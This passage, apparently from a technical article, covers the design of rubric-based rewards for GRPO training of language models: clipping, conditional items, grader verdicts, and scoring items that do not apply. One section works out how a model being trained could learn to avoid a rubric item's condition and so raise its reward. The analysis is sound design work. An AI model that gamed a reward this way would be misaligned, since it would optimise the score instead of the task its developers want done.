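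Clipping the average affects only models whose average is negative. Training has no equivalent step, because GRPO compares responses by their individual rewards. A team that wants its training reward to match the official HealthBench score should therefore leave individual rewards unclipped.

Some designers clip scores before computing a response's total. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* scores several dimensions separately and limits each score to between 0 and 100. In some dimensions, an error on a criterion subtracts half the points that meeting it would earn. A response with one criterion met, four errors and two omissions would score −14.3 in such a dimension, but the floor raises this to 0, so the errors can't reduce the credit for other dimensions.

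Designers can also limit the scores of individual items. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a continuous score for each item, which is positive when the grader judges that the response meets the item and larger when the grader is more confident. Converting these scores to yes or no, with zero as the cutoff, produced many ties. With Mistral-7B as the grader, the share of groups whose responses were ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 31.4% on one dataset. The paper's method instead clips each item's score to a range estimated from the current group, which limits extreme scores but keeps the differences within the range. It ranked responses better than the other methods in the paper's comparison.

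Clipping can also come after group normalization. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that calculates a separate advantage for each item and limits it to between −5 and 5. This keeps the distinction between bad and worse responses, but the limit can't take effect because the method uses groups of at most eight responses. When the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by G, no value in a group of G can be more than √(G − 1) standard deviations from the mean, which is 2.65 for a group of eight. A limit of 5 could only take effect in a group of more than 26 responses.

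### Alternatives to a zero floor

The table shows the advantages for the aspirin group under four choices, the last of which rewords the penalties as positive items.

| S | Zero floor | No floor | Floor at −0.5 | Positive wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −0.58 | −1.39 | −1.30 | −1.39 |
| −2 | −0.58 | −0.28 | −0.38 | −0.28 |
| 0 | −0.58 | +0.28 | +0.23 | +0.28 |
| 4 | +1.73 | +1.39 | +1.45 | +1.39 |

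The simplest alternative is to have no floor. GRPO works with negative rewards because adding the same number to every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. But without a floor, one very low total can shrink the differences between the other responses' advantages, as in the group with a total of −30. Averages over prompts are also harder to interpret and more sensitive to a few bad responses.

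Benchmark designers often keep negative totals. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) does so for a set of research tasks with 3,934 criteria, 415 of them penalties. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues argue that a floor at zero would hide the mistakes that penalty items are meant to detect. In their example, the items are worth +9, +5, +2 and −9. A response that makes the mistake and meets no other criterion scores −9/16, or −0.56, but a floor would give it the same score as a response that left everything out. When a report needs a score from 0 to 100, they clip or rescale only for the report and keep the original scores. They also report the number of serious mistakes separately, since one such mistake can matter more than its weight suggests.

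A lower floor, such as −0.5, keeps most of the order among responses with negative totals and still limits extreme values. Responses below the floor still tie, and the designer has to choose its value. The effect of a lower floor also depends on the denominator Z, unlike that of a zero floor. A total of −6 gives a reward of −0.6 when Z is 10, which a floor of −0.5 would raise to −0.5. When Z is 20, the reward is −0.3 and the floor has no effect. The same fault could therefore reach the floor on a short rubric but not on a long one. A designer who prefers to set the limit in points can clip S at a fixed total before dividing by Z.

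Positive wording makes negative rewards impossible, so it needs no floor. Within a group where the same items apply to every response, it gives the same advantages as leaving negative totals unclipped. The drawback is that it rewards empty responses. A blank response to the fever rubric with the aspirin item would score 10/20, or 0.5, so a training curve could look good even if the model wrote nothing useful.

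A designer can also score positive items and penalties separately and limit each part before combining them. Penalties then don't have to cancel positive points one for one, but the designer has to decide how much each part should count.

Fan and Yoon keep the zero floor but add a second reward, the score from their multiple-choice test of how much information a response contains. Two responses with a rubric reward of 0 can still get different training rewards if one contains more of the relevant facts. This can break ties in an all-negative group, but it doesn't restore the penalties. The aspirin response would get a higher reward than the harmless one if it contained more of those facts.

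## Deciding which conditional items apply

Someone has to decide which conditional items apply before a program can add up the achievable points. In the fever rubric, the only such decision is whether a response recommends a medicine. A team can make these decisions when it writes the rubric, prepares the prompt for training, or grades each response. The timing affects how much work grading takes and whether all the responses in a group have the same denominator.

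### Conditions on the prompt and on the response

Some conditions depend on the prompt, such as "if the user mentions a child", and others depend on the response, such as "if a medicine is recommended". A rubric writer can tell them apart by asking whether a person could determine if the condition holds without seeing any response.

A condition on the prompt holds for either all or none of the responses in a group, but a condition on the response may hold for only some of them, and training can change how often it holds.

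Some items have conditions on both the prompt and the response. Suppose an item applies only if the child is under three months old and the response recommends a medicine, and it requires the response to send the parent to a doctor first. The prompt gives the child's age. If the child is six years old, the item doesn't apply to any response in the group, and nobody needs to check the responses for medicines.

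Rewording can turn one kind of condition into the other. Item 3 of the fever rubric applies if the response recommends a medicine. The writer could reword it to apply if a good answer would recommend one, which depends only on the child's symptoms as the parent describes them. A response that should have recommended a medicine but didn't would then fail the item, whereas under the original wording the item wouldn't apply. The new wording is better if leaving out the medicine is itself a mistake.

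### Three places to make the decision

The earliest time to decide which conditional items apply is when writing the rubric. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 649 Chinese legal questions, each with its own expert-written rubric. The experts first agreed on eight standards for situations that recur across questions. One standard distinguishes clear emergencies, possible emergencies and everything else. Another distinguishes questions that name a jurisdiction, those that omit one that matters, and those where jurisdiction makes no difference. The experts then wrote items to fit the facts of each question, so the grader doesn't have to work out which situation applies.

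Writing rubrics this way is expensive. Three experts worked on each question and received between $44 and $74 apiece, so annotating the 872 questions cost about $154,000. That money also paid for reference answers and all the unconditional items, so deciding which items applied was probably a small part of the cost.

A rubric writer can't know in advance whether a response will recommend a medicine, but can sometimes reword an item so that no one has to decide whether it applies. Item 3 could become a 2-point penalty for recommending a medicine without stating its maximum dose. A response that recommends no medicine would then not be penalized, and Z is the same either way because it doesn't include penalties.

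The second option is to decide once per prompt, before the model samples any responses. This suits teams that grade many prompts with one shared list of items. A language model reads the prompt and picks the items that apply, and the program saves the selection. With 29 items on the list and 16 responses per prompt, grading every item on every response takes 29 × 16 = 464 verdicts. If the language model picks 8 items, the total falls to 29 + 8 × 16 = 157, including the 29 verdicts on whether each item applies.

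A selection error affects every response to the prompt. If the selector wrongly keeps an item about children's doses when the prompt is about an adult with a sprained ankle, all responses still have the same denominator, but a response that adds irrelevant advice about children earns points for it.

The last point to decide which items apply is during grading, when the grader judges applicability separately for each response. Only this method can settle a condition that depends on what the response contains. It adds a judgment for every conditional item on every response, and responses in the same group can have different denominators.

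If an item's condition depends only on the prompt, any difference between responses in whether the item applies is an error. Suppose the grader gets one of these conditions wrong 10% of the time, independently for each response. In a group of eight, the chance that all eight judgments agree is 0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸, or about 43%. In the other 57% of groups, the grader's errors would give the responses different denominators.

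| When the decision is made | Conditions it can settle | Cost | Denominators in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rubric | Prompt | An expert's time on every prompt | Equal |
| Once per prompt, before sampling | Prompt | One judgment per item | Equal |
| Grading each response | Prompt and response | One judgment per item per response | Can differ |

The reliable method that takes the least work is to first sort the conditional items by whether their conditions depend on the prompt or the response. The prompt conditions can then be decided once per prompt, which leaves the grader to decide only the response conditions.

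### Fitting a shared list of items to each case

In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) decide once per prompt which criteria apply. They took the physician-written HealthBench items for tasks that involve health data, such as interpreting laboratory results, and grouped those with similar meanings. They then checked the groups by hand and condensed them into 29 general criteria. One possible criterion, on the format of a SOAP note (a standard layout for clinical notes), should count only when the user asks for such a note.

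For each prompt, a language model rates the relevance of every criterion on a five-point scale, and the program keeps those that score above a threshold. A response gets 1 point for each positive criterion it satisfies and loses 1 for each negative criterion it triggers. The normalized sum is the reward for GRPO. The language model receives the user's query but not the response, so the program scores every response in a group on the same criteria, as long as it selects them once per prompt and saves the selection.

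Yang and colleagues evaluated their models with human-written rubrics from HealthBench and a Chinese clinical benchmark, to avoid grading them on the same criteria used in training. They report better performance and more stable training with Health-SCORE. Their baselines include a one-line rubric about following instructions, a fixed set of five broad criteria, and rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt. Health-SCORE differs from all of these in its criteria as well as in how it selects them, so a gain over them doesn't show how much the selection contributed.

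Google researchers built a filter that also uses the response. *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes how they replaced rating scales for health answers with a longer list of narrow yes-or-no questions, called Precise Boolean rubrics. Raters agreed with one another more often on these questions, but the list was too long for people to complete for every answer. The team therefore gave Gemini the query, the response and one criterion at a time, and asked whether the criterion was relevant. They call the shortened lists Adaptive Precise Boolean rubrics.

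The shorter lists cut evaluation time by more than half and kept the high agreement between raters. The team also compared answers written with and without the health data of 141 people with metabolic conditions. Automated scores from the yes-or-no questions consistently dropped when the data was missing, whereas scores from the rating scales were less consistent. This supports using narrow questions but doesn't test the filter.

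Saving time matters less in training, where an automated grader can work through a long list. The stronger reason to filter there is to keep items that don't apply out of the denominator. A filter that reads the response has two weaknesses here. It can select different items for two responses to the same query, even when only the query determines which items apply. It also judges relevance, which is a looser test than whether an item's condition holds. For example, an item about the maximum dose seems relevant to almost any answer about a child's fever, including one that recommends no medicine.

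### Four verdicts

A grader needs four possible verdicts for a conditional item. If the condition holds, the verdict is "met" when the response does what the item requires and "not met" when it falls short. If the condition is false, the verdict is "does not apply". If the grader lacks the evidence to decide, the verdict is "cannot be determined". A designer can choose how to score each case only if the grader reports them separately.

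Many graders offer only two verdicts. The LexRubric grader returns true or false, and is instructed to return true only when the response satisfies every requirement in the item. A response that recommends no medicine states no maximum dose, so a grader following this rule would probably return false for item 3. A response that recommended a medicine but omitted the maximum dose would get the same result.

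Rao and Callison-Burch meant *Autorubric*'s CANNOT_ASSESS verdict for missing evidence, not for items that don't apply. In the prompt, they tell the grader to use it "rarely" and give missing attachments and garbled text as examples. They also rule it out when the response fails the criterion or when the grader can make a reasonable inference. An answer that recommends rest and fluids is complete and legible, so a grader that follows the prompt is more likely to answer UNMET than CANNOT_ASSESS.

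The framework's multiple-choice items have a "not applicable" option, but the default instructions restrict it to the same cases of missing or garbled material. A team that wants either verdict to mean "the condition is false" has to replace the default prompt.

Legal examiners have a similar problem, because a student's answer to one question can determine whether a later question arises. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of methods for grading legal answers, argues that a grader should distinguish four states besides "met": not met, not applicable, uncertain and check failed. The check requires the grader to quote the passage that earns the credit, and it fails if a program can't find that passage in the answer. The grading system has then made the error, so the program should repeat the grading or refer the answer to a person, and never deduct points. The program should record this state,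 since a grader wouldn't report its own false quotation.

Nagl also wants the rubric to record why a step is missing. Suppose question A determines whether a student needs to discuss step B. One student gives a defensible "no" to A and skips B, which is right unless the exam asks for B regardless. Another gives a wrong "no" and skips B as a result. If the rubric only marked B "not applicable", it would treat both students the same. Similarly, in the fever example, a response might recommend no medicine because the child is comfortable or because it fails to account for the child's pain. According to the survey, nobody has yet tested an automatic grader of legal answers on such alternative paths.

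Adding verdicts can make graders agree less. The studies that Nagl reviews found that graders agree more on yes-or-no verdicts than on finer scales, although some of that agreement arises because coarse labels discard information. Asking two yes-or-no questions, one about the condition and one about the requirement, can keep the information without making the grader choose from a longer list.

### Conditions in penalty items

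LexRubric uses the same convention for penalty items as *Autorubric*, so "met" means the fault is present. In one example from the grader's instructions, a user has lost a job for no reason, and the response sensibly suggests collecting evidence and consulting a lawyer or labor arbitration. The penalty item describes a response that "provides clearly wrong or misleading legal information". The correct verdict is false, even though the response is good, because the grader judges whether the description fits, not whether the response deserves credit.

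An item is harder to grade when it includes a condition. One penalty item in the bicarbonate rubric described earlier deducts a point if a response gives only the full calculated dose and doesn't mention the risks of overcorrection. A response that recommends the smaller dose and doesn't mention overcorrection matches only the second half of that description. A grader that checks only for the missing warning will mark the item as met and wrongly deduct the point.

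LexRubric requires every part of an item to hold, which prevents this error because the response didn't give the full dose. The same rule causes the problem with positive items, where a response that recommends no medicine is marked as failing to give a maximum dose. For a penalty item, "not met" and "does not apply" give the same reward under the standard formula, because neither deducts points and penalties aren't part of Z. Marking either case as "met", however, would wrongly deduct points. Wording the item as one complete fault, such as "recommends the full dose without warning of overcorrection", makes that mistake less likely.

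### How reliable the judgments are

Rao and Callison-Burch measured Gemini-3-Flash's judgments of applicability as a grader on CHARM-100, their set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. One of the set's six criteria is how specific the response is. This criterion has a "not applicable" (N/A) option for questions that don't call for concrete recommendations, such as requests for a definition, so whether it applies depends on the prompt.

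| | Grader chose N/A | Grader gave a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reference label is N/A | 6 | 3 |
| Reference label is a rating | 10 | 81 |

The grader and the reference labels agreed on applicability in 87 of the 100 conversations, but a grader that never chose N/A would have agreed in 91. Cohen's kappa was only 0.412. The grader found six of the nine N/A cases, and ten of its sixteen N/A verdicts were wrong. *Autorubric* by default drops an item from the denominator when the grader chooses N/A, so 13 of the 100 conversations had the wrong denominator.

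These figures come from one criterion and one grader, with only nine N/A cases, and a language model wrote the reference labels. The experiment also predates the current version of the prompt, so the errors are little evidence of whether the present wording works. It still seems possible to tell whether the criterion applies, because a second round of annotation on 50 of the conversations matched the reference labels on applicability every time, including on three N/A cases.

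Metwally and McDuff report a larger comparison, in which three medical experts voted on whether each criterion was relevant. Gemini's filter matched the majority vote on an average of 77% of judgments, with an F1 score of 0.83. (F1 combines the share of selected criteria that were relevant with the share of relevant criteria that were selected.) Agreement between raters and the trend in average scores were similar whether Gemini or the experts did the filtering, and they conclude that an imperfect filter is good enough for evaluation.

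That conclusion may not carry over to training. Errors can cancel out in an average over many responses, but GRPO compares individual responses, and an error on one of them changes its reward relative to the others.

Agreement on ordinary verdicts can't replace these measurements. In LexRubric, Chen and colleagues found that their grader agreed with legal experts on 79.36% of items, with a kappa of 0.589. But the verdicts were only true or false, so these figures don't measure whether the grader and the experts agreed about which items applied.

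Graders can also miss a condition that the rubric doesn't state. One chemistry question that Rao and Callison-Burch used has an item worth about 2 points for fully explaining a relationship and another worth about 1 point for partially explaining it. On the partial item, the grader agreed with the human grader for only 5 of 32 students, mostly because it gave credit where the human had not. Rao and Callison-Burch call this a known difficulty with partial credit.

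A hidden condition may explain much of it. The weights of all eight items add up to about 9 points, but the maximum score is about 8, which suggests that the human graders gave the partial point only to students who had missed the point for the full explanation. As written, though, the partial item is also satisfied by a full explanation. This ambiguity also affects the denominator, Z. If a program adds up all the positive weights, Z is about 9, and a perfect answer graded as the humans did scores only about 8/9. Adding "if the response does not give the full explanation" to the partial item would help the grader, but the program would still need a rule that a response can't earn both points.

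A team can check its own grader by having people label a sample in which the condition is often false, then counting how many "does not apply" verdicts were right and how many inapplicable items the grader missed. As the CHARM-100 result shows, overall agreement can be high even when most "does not apply" verdicts are wrong.

### Asking about the condition first

A grader can get four verdicts from simple questions by asking about the condition and the requirement separately. For item 3 of the fever rubric, the grader would work in two steps.

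1. Does the response recommend a medicine for the child? If so, quote the passage. If not, give a reason.
2. If the answer is yes, does the response state the maximum dose of every medicine it recommends?

The program, not the grader, then works out the verdict.

| Response | Condition | Requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends paracetamol and states the maximum dose | Yes | Yes | Met |
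| Recommends paracetamol without a maximum dose | Yes | No | Not met |
| Recommends paracetamol and ibuprofen, with a maximum dose for only one | Yes | No | Not met |
| Recommends only rest and fluids | No | – | Does not apply |
| Mentions aspirin only to warn against it | No | – | Does not apply |
| Recommends paracetamol and refers to an attached dosing chart that the grader can't open | Yes | Unclear | Cannot be determined |

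If the grader can't answer the first question, perhaps because the text is garbled, the verdict is also "cannot be determined". A missing dose in a complete response is never a reason for that verdict, because the grader can see that the dose isn't there.

The rubric writer still has to define borderline cases, such as whether telling the parent to ask a pharmacist if paracetamol would help counts as a recommendation. A response might also recommend ibuprofen in one paragraph and advise against it in the next. Nagl warns that a grader shouldn't choose the highest-scoring reading of a contradictory answer. A simple rule for item 3 is that any recommendation makes the condition true, even if the response contradicts it elsewhere.

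The grader can answer both questions in one call, with a separate field for each answer. Two calls cost more, but they reduce the risk that a missing dose influences the judgment about whether the response recommended a medicine. In either case, the program can search the response for the quoted passage and repeat the call if it isn't there. This catches invented quotations, but it can't confirm that the passage is a recommendation.

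The procedure is meant to address the errors described above, and a team should test it on labeled examples before relying on it. If an item's condition depends only on the prompt, the first step can run once, before sampling, and the grader then receives just the requirement.

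## Scoring an item that does not apply

When the grader reports that an item does not apply, the program needs a rule for scoring it. It can drop the item, which removes its weight from both the earned and the achievable points. Or it can keep the item's weight in the achievable points and count the item as failed, count it as passed, or give it partial credit. In training, this choice can affect whether the model learns to recommend medicines at all.

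### Four responses under each rule

The table shows the rewards for four responses to the parent's question, none of which makes a false claim. Item 3, on the maximum dose, applies only to (a) and (c).

| Response | Dropped | Failed | Half credit | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Correct answer, recommends a medicine but omits the maximum dose | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (b) Correct answer, recommends no medicine | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
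| (c) Correct answer, recommends a medicine and states the maximum dose | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (d) Only says when to see a doctor, recommends no medicine | 0.375 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Response (b) earns 5 points. Dropping item 3 gives it 5/8, and counting the item as failed gives it 5/10. Half credit for the item adds 1 point, making the score 6/10, and a pass adds 2, making it 7/10.

GRPO turns these rewards into the following advantages:

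| Response | Dropped | Failed | Half credit | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Medicine, no maximum dose | −0.40 | 0 | −0.45 | −1 |
| (b) Correct, no medicine | +0.61 | 0 | +0.45 | +1 |
| (c) Medicine and maximum dose | +1.21 | +1.41 | +1.34 | +1 |
| (d) Only when to see a doctor | −1.41 | −1.41 | −1.34 | −1 |

If item 3 counts as failed, (a) and (b) get the same score, so training doesn't discourage recommending a medicine without its maximum dose any more than leaving the medicine out. If it counts as passed, their scores differ, but (a) ties with (d), which never answers the parent's question. Even a blank response would pass item 3 and score 0.2, because it recommends no medicine.

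Both rules are equivalent to rewording the item. Counting an inapplicable item as failed has the same effect as using an unconditional item that reads "recommends a medicine and states its maximum dose", while counting it as passed has the same effect as using one that reads "does not recommend a medicine without stating its maximum dose".

If the 2-point penalty suggested earlier replaces item 3, Z is 8, and the four responses score 0.375, 0.625, 0.625 and 0.375. Their advantages are the same as when the item counts as passed, but a blank response scores 0.

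### Graders with only two verdicts

A grader that can't report "does not apply" still scores the item, so one of these rules takes effect whether or not the designer chose it. For example, if the yes-or-no grader in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* marked the maximum dose as absent from a response that recommends no medicine, the item would count as failed.

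Yazdani and colleagues use a separate prompt for pitfalls. When the grader finds no pitfall, the program records a 1, meaning the response avoided it. A prohibition that doesn't apply would therefore normally count as passed. But the prompt also instructs the grader to report a pitfall if the response "fails to include what the pitfall requires". A grader could therefore report a pitfall about omitting the maximum dose even when the response recommends no medicine.

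An item's wording can also leave it unclear how to score a response to which the item doesn't apply. The grader's instructions in *RuACT* (2026), a method for training models with rubrics, allow a verdict of PRESENT only if the response meets the entire item. Suppose the item is "states the maximum dose, if it recommends a medicine". A response that recommends no medicine states no dose, but it doesn't violate the item either. If the grader reads the item differently for two responses like (b), one scores 0.5 and the other 0.7. Rewording the item in one of the two ways above removes the ambiguity.

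### Autorubric's four settings

*Autorubric* lets the user choose what happens after a CANNOT_ASSESS verdict, and it treats "not applicable" options the same way. An earlier version of the paper by Rao and Callison-Burch names inapplicable criteria as one reason for the verdict, although the current default prompt restricts it to missing evidence. That version defines four settings:

| Setting | Positive item | Penalty item |
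|---|---|---|
| SKIP (the default) | Leaves S and Z | Deducts nothing, Z unchanged |
| ZERO | Earns nothing, stays in Z | Deducts nothing |
| PARTIAL, with a value of 0.5 | Earns half its weight | Deducts half its weight |
| FAIL | Earns nothing, stays in Z | Deducts its full weight |

The PARTIAL entry for penalties applies when the partial value enters the scoring formula like any other verdict. ZERO and FAIL have the same effect on positive items but opposite effects on penalties, because ZERO counts the fault as absent and FAIL counts it as present.

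The bicarbonate rubric described earlier has 22 achievable points and a 1-point penalty for giving only the full calculated dose without warning of overcorrection. Suppose a response earns all 22 points and recommends the smaller dose, so the penalty doesn't apply. It scores 1 under SKIP and ZERO, 0.98 under PARTIAL and 0.95 under FAIL. If the penalty were 10 points, it would score 12/22, or 0.55, under FAIL.

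Assuming the worst can make sense when the grader can't see part of the evidence, such as an attachment that may contain a dangerous error. But when a penalty's condition is false, there is no fault to suspect, so FAIL is the wrong setting for penalties that don't apply. The user chooses one setting for the whole grader, so it covers both cases unless the team handles inapplicable items separately.

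No setting counts positive items that do not apply as passed and penalties that do not apply as absent. PARTIAL with a value of 1 would award those positive items in full but, under the same assumption, would also deduct the full penalties. A team that wants both behaviors has to reword its conditional items or write its own scoring rule.

SKIP also makes the score sensitive to mistakes about applicability. In CHARM-100, most of the grader's "not applicable" verdicts were wrong. The specificity criterion there has 6 of the 43 points, so a response with full marks on everything else and none for specificity should score 37/43, or 0.86. If the grader wrongly decides that specificity doesn't apply, the response scores 1.

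### When avoiding the condition pays

If a response can determine whether an item applies, the model may learn to avoid the item instead of satisfying it. Whether avoiding it earns a higher reward depends on how likely the model is to satisfy the item and on how the program scores the item when it doesn't apply.

Let w be the weight of a positive conditional item and Z the achievable points with that item included. Let S be the points the response earns on the other items, after any penalties. If the response recommends a medicine, suppose it states the maximum dose with probability q. Its expected reward is:

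(S + q × w) / Z

If it recommends no medicine and the program drops the item, its reward is S/(Z − w). Avoiding the medicine pays when:

S/(Z − w) > (S + q × w)/Z

Multiplying both sides by Z(Z − w) gives S × Z on the left and S × Z − S × w + q × w × (Z − w) on the right. Cancelling S × Z and dividing by w × (Z − w) leaves:

S/(Z − w) > q

The left side is the response's score on the remaining items. In the fever example, a response that answers correctly but doesn't say when to see a doctor scores 5/8 on those items. Avoiding medicines then raises the average score if the model would state the maximum dose less than 62.5% of the time. For a response that only says when to see a doctor, the threshold is 37.5%. A response that meets both other positive items scores 8/8, so avoiding medicines raises the average score unless the model would always state the dose. Dropping the item therefore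 creates the strongest incentive to avoid medicines when the response does best on the other items.

The expected gain from avoidance is:

(w/Z) × (S/(Z − w) − q)

If q is 0.5, the correct answer that doesn't mention a doctor gains 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.025, and the response with full marks on the other items gains 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. When several items share a condition, they all drop out together, so w is their combined weight and q is the average share of their points that the model would earn. If items about medicines made up half the achievable points and q were still 0.5, the response with full marks on the other items would gain 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

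Dropping an item gives the same reward as keeping it and awarding the same share of its points as the response earned on the other items. Response (b) scores 0.625 on the others, so dropping item 3 is equivalent to awarding 1.25 of its 2 points, and (5 + 1.25)/10 is again 0.625. Under any rule, avoiding an item raises the reward if the share awarded when the item is inapplicable is greater than q.

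| Rule | Share of the weight awarded | Avoidance pays when |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | S/(Z − w) | q is below the score on the other items |
| Count as failed | 0 | Never |
| Partial credit p | p | q is below p |
| Count as passed | 1 | q is below 1 |

Counting the item as failed creates the opposite incentive. A perfect answer that recommends no medicine scores at most 0.8. Any chance of stating the dose correctly raises the expected reward, so the model gains by recommending a medicine even if the child doesn't need one.

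Partial credit is neutral when p equals q. But q varies between prompts and changes as the model learns, so a fixed value of 0.5 will often be too high or too low. A program could instead estimate q from the responses in the group that recommended a medicine, and set p to the estimate. In the four-response example, one of the two such responses stated the maximum dose, so p would be 0.5. The estimate would be noisy in small groups, and impossible if no response recommended a medicine.

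When S is negative, dropping an item makes the reward lower than counting it as failed would. A response that makes a false claim, recommends no medicine and earns no positive points scores −4/8 = −0.5 if item 3 is dropped and −4/10 = −0.4 if it counts as failed. With a zero floor, both scores become 0.

These comparisons assume that avoiding the condition doesn't change the points from other items, but it often will. If recommending a medicine adds a 10% chance of a false claim, the expected loss is 0.4 points, which has the same effect as lowering q by 0.2. But if the correct answer is to give a medicine, a response that avoids medicines also loses the 5 points for item 1.

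Deducting points for errors on a conditional item gives a model more incentive to avoid the item. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, an error on an applicable criterion can subtract half of the criterion's points, while an omission subtracts nothing. Suppose a team used this scoring as a training reward, and the model could write its response so that a criterion didn't apply. If the model would meet the criterion half the time and make an error the other half, it would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 of the points. Avoiding the criterion would then raise the normalized score of any response that earned more than 25% of the points on the other criteria, compared with more than 50% if errors had no deduction.

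### When avoidance is the right behavior

Sometimes the designer wants the model to avoid meeting the condition that makes an item apply. If the child is comfortable and doesn't need a medicine, the response shouldn't recommend one just to earn points for the dose. If the model often gets doses wrong, sending the parent to a pharmacist may be safer. Similarly, an item may apply only if a legal answer cites a case, and no citation is usually better than an invented one. Counting the item as passed when it doesn't apply, or wording it as a penalty, suits these cases.

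If the child needs a medicine, the rubric should treat leaving it out as a separate mistake. The writer can add a positive item for recommending a suitable medicine on prompts where a good answer would recommend one. When the program drops inapplicable items, giving the new item the same weight as the conditional one is always enough to remove the incentive to leave out the medicine.

For the fever rubric, this means adding a 2-point item, which raises Z to 12. A response with full marks on items 1 and 2 that recommends no medicine now scores 8/10 = 0.8, because item 3 drops out. If it recommends a suitable medicine but omits the maximum dose, it scores 10/12 = 0.83. If it also states the maximum dose, it scores 1. If inapplicable items count as passed instead, the first two responses tie at 10/12. A designer who considers a medicine without a maximum dose worse than no medicine should therefore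 give the new item less weight or add a penalty for the missing dose.

When an item's condition depends only on the prompt, a response cannot change whether the item applies. Dropping the item is the natural rule in this case, because every response gets the same smaller denominator and a perfect answer can still score 1. For the fever prompt, counting the item as failed would cap every score at 0.8, and counting it as passed would give every response 0.2 that it did not earn. All three rules rank the responses in the same order, unless a zero floor ties some of them.

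No published training experiment seems to have compared these rules, so the incentives described here are inferred from the arithmetic, not from observed behavior. Rao and Callison-Burch checked all four *Autorubric* settings against scores calculated by hand, which tests the code but not the effect on a model. Their sensitivity tests on CHARM-100 varied factors such as the order of options, the use of graded examples and the number of graders, but did not compare the four settings.

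The effect in a real run would also depend on how much the sampled responses differ. If every response in a group recommends a medicine, GRPO can't compare them with one that doesn't, so even a large theoretical gain from avoiding medicines has no effect until the model samples such a response.

### When few or no items remain

Dropping a positive item increases the amount by which every penalty lowers the reward. A false claim lowers the reward by 4/10 = 0.4 if the response recommends a medicine and by 4/8 = 0.5 if it doesn't. The only cause is the smaller denominator, and the false claim may have nothing to do with the medicine.

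Dropping a penalty item leaves the denominator unchanged except in penalty-only rubrics, whose formula divides by the total penalty weight P. On the earlier penalty-only checklist, a response that recommends aspirin scored 0.625. If the program drops the 4-point item for false claims, P falls from 8 to 4 and the same response scores 1 − 3/4 = 0.25.

The worst case is a rubric whose positive items all depend on the same condition. Suppose a rubric awards 2 points for stating the maximum dose and 3 for stating how long to wait between doses, both only when the response recommends a medicine, and deducts 4 for a false claim. Consider two responses that make no false claims. One recommends a medicine and states the maximum dose but not the interval, so it scores 2/5 = 0.4. The other recommends no medicine, so no positive item applies and it scores 1 under *Autorubric*'s penalty-only formula.

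If the writer deleted the penalty for false claims, nothing would remain to score, and the same response would get 0 even though it never incurred that penalty.

A rubric writer can prevent both outcomes by including at least one positive item that always applies. *PRBench* requires every rubric to have a positive item, but that isn't enough if the only positive item is conditional.

If no applicable items remain, the program can also record that the response has no score. Drupal's *Rubrics and deterministic checks*, a documentation page for software that evaluates AI output, describes a similar approach for a rubric that uses another rubric as one of its checks. If the program can't run anything in the inner rubric, it treats that check as one it can't run and continues the evaluation.

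In GRPO, if a response has no score, the program can exclude it from the group's mean and standard deviation and set its advantage to zero. Training then makes the response neither more nor less probable. If the response instead got a reward of zero and the others averaged 0.6, its advantage would be negative, and training would make it less probable even though it couldn't be assessed with the rubric.

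### When the grader fails

A verdict can also be missing because the grading system failed. The network connection may have dropped, or the grader may have returned text that the program can't parse. These failures give no information about whether the item applies.

Inspect, the evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), handles failures differently depending on where they occur. Under AISI's *Scoring Policy*, if the model being tested doesn't give its answer in the required format, the answer counts as incorrect and stays in the denominator. If a grader model returns a verdict that the program can't read, Inspect marks the sample as unscored and excludes it from the average. It records other scoring failures, such as an error from the grader's provider, as errors.

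In the policy's example, one answer is correct, one is incorrect, one causes a scoring error and one gets an unreadable verdict. The reported accuracy is 1/2, because only two answers received a readable verdict. Dividing by all four would give 1/4 and count two grading failures against the model.

*RuACT* treats an unusable answer as the model's failure. If the program can't extract a final answer, it records NOT_PRESENT for every item. On the fever rubric, the response then scores 0 because it earns no points and incurs no penalty. The rule is particularly useful when a rubric phrases prohibitions positively. An unusable answer makes no false claim and might otherwise earn 4 of 14 points for that, but under this rule it earns none. If scores can fall below zero, though, an unusable answer still scores higher on the original fever rubric than a readable one that only makes a false claim.

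When the grader makes a separate call for each item, one verdict can be missing while the others are fine. Suppose this happens to response (c), which should score 0.7.

| Failed call | Item dropped | Item counted as failed |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| Item 2 | 7/7 = 1.00 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Item 3 | 5/8 = 0.63 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.47 |

If the three failures are equally likely, dropping the item nearly preserves the average reward, while counting it as failed lowers the average by a third. But GRPO compares individual responses, and dropping the item can still change this response's reward to between 0.40 and 1.00. Dropping is therefore reasonable for a benchmark average with occasional failures, but not for a training reward.

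When a grading call fails, a training program should keep the response and repeat only the grading. Inspect's built-in graders don't do this automatically when a verdict is unreadable. Inspect has an optional retry setting for errors, but it can rerun the whole sample and generate a new answer. In training, that would replace responses that cause grading errors, which could bias the group toward responses that are easy to grade.

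If the retries also fail, the program can leave the response out of the group or drop the item for every response in the group. Dropping the item treats the responses equally but discards the verdicts that succeeded for that item.

The cause of a grading failure isn't always clear. The grader may fail because the response is too long for it to process. If the program always leaves such responses out, training never discourages them. Recording a reason for each failure makes the pattern visible, and UK AISI defines separate codes for unreadable answers, refusals, empty answers and grader failures.

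Averaging can hide unscored results. When Inspect runs a sample twice and gets one correct answer and one unscored result, its default method reports a score of 1 and no unscored samples. A team that averages repeated grades in training should count the unscored results first.

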